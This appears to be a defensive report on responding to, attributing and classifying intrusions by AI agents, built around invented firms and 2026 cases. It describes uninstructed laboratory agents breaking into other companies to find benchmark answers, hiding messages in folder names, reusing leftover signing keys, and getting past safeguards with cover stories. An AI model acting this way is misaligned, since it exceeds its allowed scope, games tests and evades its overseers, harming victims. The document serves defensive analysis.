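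The first, second and last of these matter most in the opening hours of an intrusion. Mboizi (2026), in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*, emphasises deciding who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. But written authority is of little use if nobody is there to exercise it. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight, and called for federal funding of shared round-the-clock monitoring.

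CISA and the FBI mainly address victims of directed agents. NIST, NSA and CISA have published ten voluntary practices for organisations whose own agents get out of control. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarises them.

### The first hours, in order

Suppose Harrow's analyst sees some of these signs at ten past two. Most of the work can go ahead even though the analyst does not know whether a criminal sent the agent, somebody hijacked it, or it broke in without any instruction to do so.

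| Step | What Harrow does | Does it depend on intent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm | Phones the developer whose account logged in | No |
| 2. Isolate | Disables the account and disconnects the build server from the network, but leaves it switched on | No |
| 3. Preserve | Copies the server's memory, disk and logs | No |
| 4. Replace credentials | Replaces every password and key that the server could read, working from a clean machine | No |
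| 5. Search | Checks other machines, outgoing traffic and accounts on outside services | No |
| 6. Eradicate | Removes programs, accounts, keys and notes that the intruder left | No |
| 7. Predict | Judges whether to expect a ransom demand or another attempt, and whether a threat of prosecution would help | Yes |

Responders isolate the server before copying evidence because the intruder may still be at work. They have to leave it on because switching it off erases its memory, which may hold the only readable copy of the intruder's tools. CISA recommends practising evidence collection beforehand, including memory captures and disk images.

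Responders to a human intrusion sometimes hold back until they have found all the intruder's ways in, so that they can close them together before the intruder notices and switches to another route. The July agent regained access when defenders closed one path, which is a reason to close as many as possible at once. But waiting to find every route is riskier when the intruder works through the night, running a command every eleven seconds. Harrow should isolate everything it already knows about and keep searching, on the assumption that it has missed something.

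Some of the best evidence may be on other people's machines. Hugging Face retrieved logs from the agent's outside base while trying to stop the intrusion, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). If Harrow finds such a base, it should quickly ask the hosting company to preserve the contents, because Harrow has permission to investigate only its own network.

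Replacing credentials has to cover more than passwords. Some systems use a signing key to issue temporary passes to other programs. An intruder with a copy of the key can issue its own passes that look genuine. The July agents obtained such a key at Hugging Face, noze reports, and no longer needed to steal individual passes. If Harrow replaced only the two passwords it knew about, an intruder with a copy of Harrow's signing key could still issue its own passes.

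The last row of the table is different because predicting what an intruder will do depends on a theory of its goal. A criminal group that copies a customer database will often demand money for it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a test, so no ransom demand was going to come. A team that took the lack of a demand as a sign of a minor intrusion would have been badly wrong.

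Deterrence works on people and organisations. A public accusation or a criminal investigation may make the operator of a directed agent more careful or lead a laboratory to tighten its sandbox. But neither will halt an agent that is already running unless it prompts someone to stop the agent.

A human group that still wants the data may try again in a month, but an uninstructed agent may try again within minutes if its task is still running, or never if the operator has ended the task. Harrow can't tell whether the task is still running, so it should plan for an early return until it has identified the operator and the operator has confirmed that the agent is off. Even then, another agent with a similar task might find what the first one left behind.

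### Removing leftover keys and notes

This happened at OpenAI on 19 July. In a new test run, agents built on a different internal model found material from the earlier activity in a part of the Artifactory store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. It included an encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for making administrator passes. The agents decrypted the key and made a new pass, which Artifactory accepted. From there they gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud.

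The earlier agents had therefore done much of the work. OpenAI notes that agents that could create new administrator credentials did not need to keep a hidden program running on the target. A responder who searched only for malicious programs could have declared the system clean while agents could still get in.

The new model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next public model, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The case does not prove that an unrelated agent would have used the material in the same way, but it seems likely. An agent that can read files and recognise what they are for could use a working key and the accompanying code without sharing any history with the agent that left them. Human intruders have long left back doors, and other criminals have sometimes found them. Agents make such reuse more likely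 because they search widely when stuck and can follow written notes from any source.

Notes are harder to remove than keys because they don't have to look like notes. The agents' first message board in Artifactory used text files, but for the second they put their messages in folder names, so someone looking for suspicious files would have missed them.

OpenAI's later clean-up was much more thorough. Besides removing the message repositories and administrator accounts, responders shut down workloads that the agents had created, wiped the machines they knew to be compromised, and started to rebuild the whole cluster along with its database and storage. They eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment. They also saved copies of the agents' files from the outside software-package platform before removing the public versions. The order mattered because OpenAI found the Hugging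 Face credentials in those copies.

A victim also has to look outside its own network. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 547 objects it catalogued in the two public repositories, including stolen files that were largely intact. Other people, or their agents, could in principle have done the same. Harrow should assume that any credential an agent has posted publicly is compromised, even if the post disappears an hour later.

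### When hosted models refuse to help

An agent's speed also gives investigators more activity to review. Hugging Face had a very long log to examine, and the agent had encoded much of its material. A simple search found only a quarter of the secrets the agent had taken, according to noze. The responders found the rest after they worked out the encoding.

The responders first tried to do the analysis with leading models hosted by commercial providers. Their requests contained large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The responders then decoded the agent's material with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

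Hugging Face pointed out that safeguards had stopped the defenders while no usage policy had restrained the attacker. It explicitly rejected the conclusion that the safeguards therefore do more harm than good, and there are good reasons to agree with the company.

A model provider sees the text of a request but usually cannot check its purpose. A request to explain how attack code works looks the same whether it comes from the victim or from someone who wants to reuse the code. If providers accepted an unverified claim to be an incident responder, attackers would make the same claim. Attackers use hosted models when they can. In the Unit 42 case with more than 460 targets, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code to test connections.

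OpenAI's experience also suggests that safeguards can restrain agents that nobody told to attack, and so do more than get in the way of honest users. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to below one per cent of the original level when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The company designed this test itself, and the test concerned instructions to the model more than the filters that blocked Hugging Face.

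The usual proposal for reducing the harm to defenders is trusted access. A provider verifies a security team's identity and work in advance, then relaxes certain filters for the team's account and logs its use. Anthropic has already worked with selected companies in this way. CyberScoop reports that in April 2026 it brought Palo Alto Networks and other large technology companies together in Project Glasswing to find and fix security defects with its Mythos model.

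Trusted access would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had arranged it before July, because a provider can't vet an applicant carefully during an emergency. Small firms may find it hard to qualify. A trusted account is also worth stealing, and a company with an intruder in its network can't easily promise that nobody else is using its accounts. Even with trusted access, the company would still have to send evidence outside its own systems.

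Defenders should therefore arrange trusted access where they can and also have a model they can run themselves. Hugging Face recommends choosing and vetting this model before an incident, and noze adds that the response plan should name it and the team should test it. A firm of Harrow's size may not own machines powerful enough to run one, but it could hire an incident response company that does and ask for a demonstration on old attack logs before an incident.

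## Attribution: what the evidence can show

Once Harrow has shut the intruder out, its customers and insurer will want to know who was responsible. Most of the established methods security analysts use to answer that question still work when the intruder is an agent. However, many of the analysts' best clues have come from human habits, such as keeping office hours or reusing an old username, and an agent's operator may leave few traces of such habits on the victim's machines.

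### How analysts work towards a name

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out a framework that analysts still use. It divides an intrusion into single steps, called events, and describes each event with the same four features: an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. The model is named after a diagram that places one feature at each corner of a diamond.

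The login at ten past two is one such event. The victim is Harrow, the capability is a stolen password, and the infrastructure is the machine at the unfamiliar address. The adversary corner is empty, as it usually is when defenders first discover an event. The analyst tries to fill it by following leads from the other corners, which Caltagirone and colleagues call pivoting. For example, Harrow could ask the hosting company who rented the machine, or ask other firms whether they have seen the address.

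An intruder often works through somebody else's machine, so the victim can easily mistake the machine's owner for the intruder. For example, the application that OpenAI's agents took over on Modal in July belonged to a customer who was also a victim.

Analysts give each feature its own confidence value. This suits agent cases well, because Harrow might be nearly certain about the address but have no idea who was using it.

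The adversary corner of the Diamond Model is harder to fill in when nobody ordered the break-in. Caltagirone and colleagues state as an axiom that behind every event there is an adversary "taking a step towards an intended goal". When someone directs an agent to break in, that person is the adversary and the agent is the capability. But for the July intrusion, naming OpenAI as the adversary would suggest that the company wanted to break into Hugging Face, and naming the agents would leave out the company that was running them. The model treats intent as a lower-level detail of the relationship between adversary and victim, so an analyst can record that OpenAI ran the agents and leave the intent blank until there is evidence about it.

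Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe three levels of attribution in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*. The tactical level concerns how the intrusion worked, the operational level the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level who was responsible and why. Analysts are usually less certain at each successive level. They can establish from logs how an intruder got in, but can only infer a motive by comparing hypotheses.

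Varied sources help most at the strategic level. In 1998 investigators discovered that foreign spies had been stealing data from the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The investigators combined the network evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the campaign, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan concluded that only states could attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. That conclusion now needs qualifying, because a model provider may hold the intruder's instructions in plain words.

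### Provisional names and careful wording

Analysts often notice that several intrusions share features long before they can name anyone. Caltagirone and colleagues call such a set an activity group, and security companies usually give it a label. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) uses the label GTG-1002. Malpedia, a catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists 37 such labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report alone. A label is a placeholder for whoever was behind the activity, and analysts may later split the group, merge it with another or attach a name to it. Companies use different methods to define these groups, so one company's campaign can be part of another's.

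Agents make the boundaries between activity groups harder to draw. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, including an attack on Taiwan that its Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August. The attackers in that incident used the same underlying agent framework as a separate individual whom Unit 42 had already documented. Tenable counts three actors, and its cluster includes both agents that somebody sent to attack and agents that escaped containment. The grouping is useful for following a trend, but a reader who took it for an activity group in the older sense would wrongly look for one adversary.

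Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and attribute one source's activity to several groups. The dozens of tool families that HiddenLayer found in the July agents' storage came from one laboratory's tests, but they could have looked like the work of different groups.

The wording of public statements should reflect these uncertainties. Rid and Buchanan recommend the vocabulary of intelligence estimates, which the American analyst Sherman Kent described as "a mix of fact and judgment". It helps to state the likelihood of a conclusion separately from the quality of the evidence for it. Harrow might report that the intruder was probably an agent, that the evidence for this is moderately good, and that Harrow has no view on who ran the agent.

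Small changes in wording can change what an attribution means. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) called one espionage campaign "suspected Russia-linked", while CyberScoop, covering the same Anthropic report, called it "Russian-aligned". The word "suspected" marks the connection to Russia as uncertain, whereas "Russian-aligned" has no such qualifier but could describe people who merely share Russia's interests.

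### Six answers to "who"

"Who did it?" has at least six possible answers when the intruder is an agent: the machine that sent the commands, the harness, the model, the customer account through which somebody used the model, the operator, and the company, government or criminal group for which the operator was working. (The "adversary operator" in the Diamond Model is different. It means the person who carries out the hacking, a role that an agent may now largely fill.)

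| Answer | Evidence for it | In the July case |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Network addresses, hosting companies' logs | Several, including an application on Modal |
| Harness | Recovered scripts, configuration files, standard prompts | Apparently one built for security research |
| Model | Configuration files, the provider's records | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Account | The provider's login, payment and usage records | No customer account, since OpenAI ran the models itself |
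| Operator | Wording of the task, reused aliases, payment details | OpenAI |
| Organisation | Signs of employment, funding or orders | OpenAI |

Answering one of these questions correctly may not help much with the next. For example, anyone can download a public harness. A thief may be using a customer's account, and an employee who starts an agent from an office computer may be acting privately. But investigators can take the questions in the table out of order. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence when it still didn't know which model it was dealing with.

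An attribution should therefore specify which question it answers. "Claude attacked about thirty organisations" and "a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked about thirty organisations" could both describe GTG-1002, but the evidence for each is very different. *Threat Attribution Framework*, a recent guide from the security company Trend Micro that is based on the Diamond Model, notes that attribution rarely depends on a single indicator.

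### The human traces that an agent removes

Working hours used to be one of the more helpful clues. In 2014 the United States indicted five officers of the Chinese army for hacking. Rid and Buchanan recount that the officers' command-and-control systems were active during business hours in Shanghai and inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. An agent can work at all of these times, but some of the pattern may survive if it has to wait for a person's approval. Pauses that repeatedly end at nine in the morning in one time zone would be weak evidence of where that person lives. An uninstructed agent doesn't wait for approval, so it may leave no such pattern.

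The language used in an intruder's code is also weaker evidence of who is responsible when an AI agent wrote the code. The code in the Careto spying campaign, which the security company Kaspersky exposed in 2014, contained Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. But a model can write fluent comments in many languages, and its choice of language may reflect its training or the harness rather than the operator's background.

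Investigators have identified many intruders through their personal mistakes. A similar mistake helped expose the operator of Silk Road, an illegal drug market, who advertised it under a username that also appeared beside an email address containing his real name. A model has no old forum accounts for investigators to trace. It does make mistakes, but a wrong guess about a file's location doesn't help identify who gave it the task.

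A shared tool can connect two attacks when few people have access to it. Researchers linked the Duqu spying program to Stuxnet, which had sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, partly because the two shared code that was not widely available. GTG-1002, by contrast, relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, which anyone can obtain. An agent can also write a new program for each target, which leaves investigators less to compare.

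An attacker's skill used to narrow the list of suspects as well. Rid and Buchanan argued that hardly anyone except a few governments could have built and tested Stuxnet. Anthropic's September 2026 report, according to CyberScoop, concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that separated state-sponsored hackers from lone criminals. Its cases included a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing exploits, programs that take advantage of software weaknesses. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and questioned whether technical sophistication or a broad range of techniques shows how dangerous an attacker is. That sample leaves out attackers Anthropic failed to catch. Neither finding means that anyone can now build another Stuxnet, which required detailed knowledge of one particular plant. But the competence of a break-in at a firm like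 Harrow is no longer much evidence of who was behind it.

Even the choice of victim can mislead investigators when the agent makes it. In the campaign against more than 460 targets that Unit 42 described in July, the agent searched an index of internet-connected machines, found 25,209 exposed Chinese systems running one product, and sampled about 100 of them. The operator was a Chinese speaker based in China, so an investigator who assumed that attackers avoid their own country would have looked abroad. The operator's manual attacks were more informative. The operator made repeated attempts on a Malaysian government body over several days, with adjusted settings and a hidden network address, which suggests that they particularly wanted access there.

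### Evidence at the operator and the provider

Unit 42 could tell the manual attacks from the agent's because the agent, in response to a command from its operator, started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed its whole workspace to the internet. The researchers found target lists, access keys, configuration files, command history and the agent's session logs. They used this material and the operator's public GitHub activity to connect the campaign to two aliases and the city of Zhuhai.

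The files also showed that all of the agent's recovered attempts failed, while the operator, working manually, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. A victim looking only at its own logs might have attributed the operator's successes to the agent.

The operator had tried to avoid leaving evidence. Two of the AI tools sent their traffic through an outside relay, and the operator had set one of them not to store responses locally. That setting had no effect on OpenAI's safety records. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had flagged and disabled an account that it believes was connected with the campaign.

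Caltagirone and colleagues have a category for companies whose services an adversary depends on, such as internet providers and domain registrars. A model provider belongs in this category but usually knows far more than the others. A registrar may know who paid for a web address, but a model provider may also know when the customer typed each instruction, in which language, and what the customer wanted the agent to do. The provider's logs may therefore still contain much of what an agent removes from the victim's logs.

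These records are less useful if the customer reaches the provider through a reseller or relay. The provider may then see only that company's account and address, and investigators will need its help as well. If an account was stolen, its payment details identify the person it was stolen from.

### Two cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for it. The campaign, GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

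Anthropic could see the standing instruction file that the criminal operator had given Claude Code, which no victim could have found in its own logs. Claude Code read the file in every session. It contained preferred methods of attack and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. According to a simulated version that Anthropic published, it also included an instruction to reply in Russian. This suggests that the operator read Russian, though someone who expected investigators to see the file could have added the instruction to mislead them.

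Anthropic did not name the criminal or a country, and gave no figure for how much of the work Claude had done. It said Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how much money to demand. It banned the accounts and shared technical indicators with partners.

In November the company went much further with GTG-1002. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. The operators chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless.

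#### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but did not explain what it counted as a unit of work.

The human share of an intrusion depends heavily on whether it is measured by time or by decisions. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and people spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and people spent five to twenty minutes. People account for 3 to 5 percent of the total time if both times are taken at the low end of their ranges or both at the high end. Pairing the longest human times with the shortest machine times raises that to about 14 percent. But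 people chose all the targets, approved the move from searching to attacking and decided which data to keep. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. If the group did other work by hand or with another model, the agent's true share of the work would be lower. The figure is reasonable evidence that the agent did most of the visible work, but it is a poor measure of responsibility. People who choose the target and decide what to steal are no less responsible when an agent carries out the intrusion.

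#### The basis for naming China

Anthropic stated with "high confidence" that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report does not explain the basis for that confidence. The report describes the operators as well resourced and professionally coordinated, lists targets that would interest an intelligence service, and mentions signs that the operators passed their access to other teams. These details are consistent with state sponsorship but do not point to China in particular. Anthropic presumably had account details or information from partners that it did not publish.

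When the report came out, several security researchers complained that outsiders could not check it. It contained no network addresses, file traces or other indicators of compromise that a company could search for in its own logs. Anthropic corrected its summary the next day, which had given the peak speed as thousands of requests per second instead of thousands of requests, often several per second. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis of the case by an AI policy institute, treated the operation as a notable advance but observed that its actual impact was unknown.

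The complaint is stronger against some of Anthropic's conclusions than others. The company is best placed to know what people typed into Claude and what Claude did in response, so there is little reason to doubt that its model carried out intrusions. But readers have only the company's word for who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also had some incentive to tell a striking story, because its report recommends AI for cyber defence and the company sells AI.

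There can be good reasons to withhold evidence, since publishing it may show the attackers how to avoid detection next time or expose victims or partners. Anthropic said that it informed the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, who may have been able to check parts of the account. But Rid and Buchanan make a strong case for publishing more, because details make an attribution more credible, let outsiders correct or extend it, and help other defenders. Anthropic could have published a few indicators, or at least described what kind of evidence supported each conclusion, without revealing how it caught the group.

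### When there is no provider to ask

Anthropic would have had none of this evidence if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. The operators could then have deleted their own records or never kept any.

An open-weight model can still have a provider, because many customers lack the hardware to run such models and use them through a hosting service. In Unit 42's July case, the operator used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service, so the company may hold records of the campaign, though a foreign investigator might not be able to obtain them. An operator who runs the model privately leaves no such records with a provider.

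Investigators then have to rely on older methods. They can trace rented computers, payments and command-and-control traffic, or wait for the operator to expose a workspace by accident. A police force may be able to seize the machines. A small victim has few of these options, and may be unable to trace the intrusion past the harness or even past the first address.

Attackers who know that provider records can help identify them have a good reason to use private models for serious work. Successful attributions from those records will then mostly involve attackers who were careless or needed a hosted model's greater ability. Because these cases are a biased sample of attacks by agents, a growing number of published attributions would not show that attribution was becoming easier in general.

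### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company that stores files for businesses and researchers, discovers an intrusion. It considers three explanations: an AI agent broke in on its operator's orders, an AI agent being tested at a laboratory broke in without being told to, or people broke in using ordinary scripts.

Larkfield uses Bayes' rule to weigh the three explanations. It starts with a probability for each one, called a prior. For each new clue, it estimates how likely the clue would be if each explanation were true, called a likelihood. It multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, then rescales the three results to add up to 100 percent. All the numbers here are illustrative rather than measured.

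| | Directed agent | Uninstructed laboratory agent | People with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of machine-scale activity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Probability after this clue** | **95%** | **2.4%** | **2.4%** |
| Likelihood that the only customer data taken is benchmark material | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| **Probability after this clue** | **65%** | **33%** | **2%** |
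| Likelihood that a laboratory finds the stolen credentials in its own evaluation runs | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| **Probability after this clue** | **0.4%** | **99.6%** | **0.01%** |

The first clue is the scale and pace of the activity. Multiplying gives 0.39 for a directed agent (0.78 × 0.5) and 0.01 for each of the other two explanations, so the probability of a directed agent is 0.39 / 0.41, or about 95 percent. The clue is strong evidence against people with scripts, but it doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of agent because both would behave this way.

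Larkfield then finds that the intruder ignored customers' payroll and contracts and copied only files for a benchmark, a standard test of AI models. A thief would rarely be so selective, but an agent looking for test answers often might be. This finding raises the probability of the laboratory explanation from about one in forty to one in three. Larkfield now has good reason to ask laboratories about their tests, although a directed agent remains the more likely explanation.

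Finally, a laboratory searches its own evaluation records and finds credentials that the intruder stole from Larkfield, which Larkfield could not have discovered on its own. This finding is 500 times as likely under the laboratory explanation as under either of the others, and it raises the probability of the laboratory explanation above 99 percent. It is the strongest of the clues, and would have raised that probability to about 93 percent even without the benchmark files.

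The result is also fairly robust to the starting guess. If Larkfield had given the laboratory explanation a prior of 0.002 and added the difference to the directed agent, the probability after two clues would have been only about 5 percent, but the third would still have raised it to 96 percent. A prior of zero would have stayed at zero whatever the evidence. Hugging Face's first notice left out the true explanation, a laboratory's own test. Larkfield's list also omits an agent hijacked by an outsider and an uninstructed agent at an ordinary business, so Larkfield should keep some probability for explanations it has not thought of.

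The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent given each explanation. For example, if Larkfield knew that a directed agent was responsible, learning about one clue would not change how much it expected another. Real clues are often not independent in this way. Suppose an analyst counts rapid commands and activity throughout the night as two clues, each with the likelihoods in the table for machine-scale activity. The probability that people with scripts were responsible then falls from 2.4 percent to about 0.25 percent. But both clues largely reflect the same fact, that software was doing the work, so most of the added certainty is unjustified.

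Rid and Buchanan warn that the Diamond Model's mathematical notation may already suggest more precision than the evidence allows. For the same reason, Larkfield should not announce that it is 99.6 percent sure. The calculation is useful because it shows which clue matters most and which assumptions Larkfield should check.

### False flags

A false flag is evidence planted or arranged by an intruder to make investigators blame someone else. Working hours and language were always fairly easy to fake. Agents make some kinds of deception even easier, because an operator can tell the agent to write in a particular language or imitate another group's methods throughout an attack. A criminal may also want to make a deliberate theft look like a laboratory's accident, now that such accidents are widely known to happen.

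In Larkfield's case, suppose that one directed agent in ten is told to take only benchmark files, for this reason. The probability of seeing that clue if the agent was directed rises from 0.02 to about 0.12. After two clues, the probability that the intruder was a laboratory agent is then 8 percent instead of 33. The third clue still raises it to about 98 percent, provided the criminal cannot get Larkfield's credentials into a laboratory's records.

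OpenAI's agents found many credentials on the open internet in July, so the criminal could post stolen ones where a laboratory's agents were likely to pick them up. If this raises the third likelihood for a directed agent from 0.001 to 0.05, the final probability of a laboratory agent drops to about 46 percent. Two of the clues no longer count as independent evidence, because the same person arranged both.

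The match could mislead even if nobody intended to deceive. If the credentials had leaked before the break-in, a laboratory's agents might have found them while someone else broke into Larkfield. If each of the other two explanations had a likelihood of 0.05 and there were no false flag, the probability that the intruder was a laboratory agent would be about 83 percent.

Larkfield and the laboratory can test for both problems by checking how the credentials reached the evaluation runs. A copy downloaded from a public page would prove little, but an outsider would find it very hard to fake a record of the laboratory's agent reading the credentials from Larkfield's server at a time that matches Larkfield's logs.

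## Intent categories: directed, hijacked and uninstructed agents

Suppose Larkfield and the laboratory compare their logs and agree that the laboratory's agent broke in. They still don't know whether anyone wanted it to. If somebody at the laboratory ordered the break-in, it was a crime with a motive. If an outsider planted text that the agent followed, investigators also have to find that outsider. If nobody told the agent to break in, there is no culprit of the usual kind, and standard incident categories fit badly.

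### How existing schemes use intent

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) divides the sources of harm to computer systems into four types.

| Type | What it covers | What the analyst rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the victim's dependence on computers | Capability, intent and targeting |
| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | Range of effects |
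| Structural | Equipment or software that fails through age, exhausted resources or conditions beyond its expected limits | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Natural disasters and failures of outside infrastructure, such as the power supply | Range of effects |

Several of these types can cause the same harm. In one of NIST's examples, a server could go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. The type determines how the analyst estimates the chance of harm. The analyst typically assesses an adversary's intent, capability and targeting. For everything else, the analyst uses historical evidence and other data, such as how often storms have cut the power.

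An uninstructed agent doesn't fit well anywhere in the table. Structural failure is the closest match, because an agent is software and the July agents operated well outside their expected limits. But an analyst who chose that type would not rate capability or targeting, two of the most useful things to know about those agents. They could find unreported weaknesses, and they had identified Hugging Face as a likely place to find test answers. The historical record is also short, and it goes out of date whenever a more capable model appears. Treating the agents as adversaries would give a better forecast, but the analyst would then have to rate their intent, and even the lowest rating on NIST's scale describes an adversary who wants to take over, disrupt or deface the victim's systems.

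Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches. Its analysts use VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which records the actor, the action and the motive separately. Verizon lists seven categories of action, including hacking and error. The motives in VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) include money, espionage, ideology, a grudge, fear, fun or curiosity, convenience, and helping with a different attack. For an unintentional action, the analyst enters "not applicable" as the motive. According to VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), an actor can be malicious or not, and can act intentionally or not. External actors include nature and chance.

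Unintended breaches are common. In the 2024 data that Verizon's *VERIS Actors* describes, people inside the victim organisation were responsible for 35 percent of breaches, and 73 percent of those were errors. These errors made up about a quarter of all breaches, and many involved sending data to the wrong person.

An analyst could therefore record the July intrusion as hacking by an external actor with no applicable motive. This describes the intrusion better than any of NIST's four types, but it is still odd, because the agents spent days looking for ways into other companies' systems, which is unlike a slip such as misaddressing an email. "Convenience" would explain their behaviour better, since breaking in looked like an easier way to get the answers than solving the tasks, but it might lead a reader to think that OpenAI's staff had chosen the shortcut.

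In 2024 Verizon reported no sign of generative AI in its incident data and joked that it would not be adding "Evil AGI" to the list of actors. Two years later, in a passage quoted by The National Law Review, it described attacks that people had started but in which "the agent makes executive decisions about the targets".

STIX is a standard format that security teams use to exchange threat intelligence. OASIS Open (2025), the standards body that maintains it, defines threat actors as individuals, groups or organisations "believed to be operating with malicious intent". Yet the standard also lists "accidental" as a motivation, for someone who causes harm inadvertently, and "insider-accidental" as a type of threat actor. Taken literally, these entries contradict the definition. They probably exist because analysts needed a way to record cases such as a well-meaning employee exposing a database.

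STIX also distinguishes a director, who sets the goals of an attack, from an agent, who carries it out. Both are roles for threat actors, which are people or organisations, so an AI agent fits more naturally under "tool", OASIS Open's term for legitimate software that threat actors can use in attacks. A team can record that a tool targeted a company without naming any threat actor, which would be an accurate but minimal record of the July intrusion. Teams can also add their own values to the list of motivations, such as "uninstructed", though a new value would be of little use until other teams adopted it.

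### The US definition of an SI control incident

The American agencies wrote their October 2026 definition with uninstructed agents specifically in mind. According to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an SI control incident is an occurrence that meets three conditions:

- One or more SI agents takes "significant uninstructed actions".
- Those actions "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures".
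- The operator imposed these to set the limits of the task or to keep the agent under human oversight.

An action counts as "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

An SI control incident can happen while an organisation is developing, testing or using an agent, even if it affects no one outside the organisation. OpenAI would therefore have had one by 26 June, when agents obtained administrator rights in its package store, about two weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face's production systems.

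A near-miss is an occurrence in which there was a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an SI control incident, but none happened. For example, an operator might discover an open route from its sandbox to the internet before any agent has used it.

Deciding what counts as "significant" takes judgement. The first note that an OpenAI agent left for others in the package store seems trivial, but the message board grew from such notes, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to restrict agents to intended communication channels. One laboratory might call such a note an incident, another a near-miss, and a third might not record it. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and leave a common severity score for future work. Until a common score exists, a laboratory may report more incidents than its competitors only because it keeps better records.

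In a footnote, the agencies count an agent's actions as instructed if it acts on text that an adversary planted, or if they result from an intentional backdoor in its model (a hidden change that makes the model misbehave, usually in response to some signal). They therefore do not treat those actions as the primary cause of an SI control incident. This is sensible because the remedies differ. After a hijacking, the operator has to find out how the outsider reached the agent and close that route. After an uninstructed intrusion, the operator has to change the agent's training, instructions or limits. But an operator whose agent was hijacked may conclude that it has nothing to report. It will usually still have a cybersecurity incident, because somebody has interfered with its systems without permission.

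Another footnote explains that the source of an SI control incident is an AI system, while the target of a cybersecurity incident is a computer system or its information. An event can be both, as in July, or only one. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause an SI control incident without breaking into anything. A thief who uses a stolen password causes a cybersecurity incident with no agent involved. The distinction helps victims such as Hugging Face, which could correctly declare a cybersecurity incident from its own logs days before anyone knew the source.

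### Hard cases

An operator's instructions rarely cover everything an agent does, so some intrusions are hard to classify. Knowing that an agent worked autonomously doesn't help classify them. In the Cairn campaign, for example, people ordered the operations, but Unit 42 describes the agents as breaching their targets autonomously.

#### An agent attacks a different target

Suppose a thief tells an agent to steal designs from a chip maker. The chip maker's defences are good, so the agent breaks into its accountants' systems and uses their access to reach the designs. Whether the thief "directed" the break-in at the accountants depends on how broadly one reads the order. An order to "get the designs however you can" covers it, but one that named only the chip maker's network arguably doesn't.

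The accountants should treat the agent as directed in both cases. The break-in served the thief's goal, and there is a person who may want their data, return for more or respond to the threat of arrest. VERIS already has a suitable motive, helping with a different attack. Calling the agent directed would be more of a stretch if it had confused the chip maker with a bakery of the same name, because the thief gains nothing from the bakery, though the bakery would still have a criminal to look for.

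#### A penetration test leaves its scope

Harrow hires a testing company, which tells its agent to break into Harrow's booking service. The contract permits attacks only on that service, and the agent's instructions set the same limit. The agent finds a password for the separate company that handles Harrow's payments and uses it to log in, although that company has not agreed to be tested. The limits in the contract are an explicit control, so the testing company has an SI control incident and the payment company has a cybersecurity incident.

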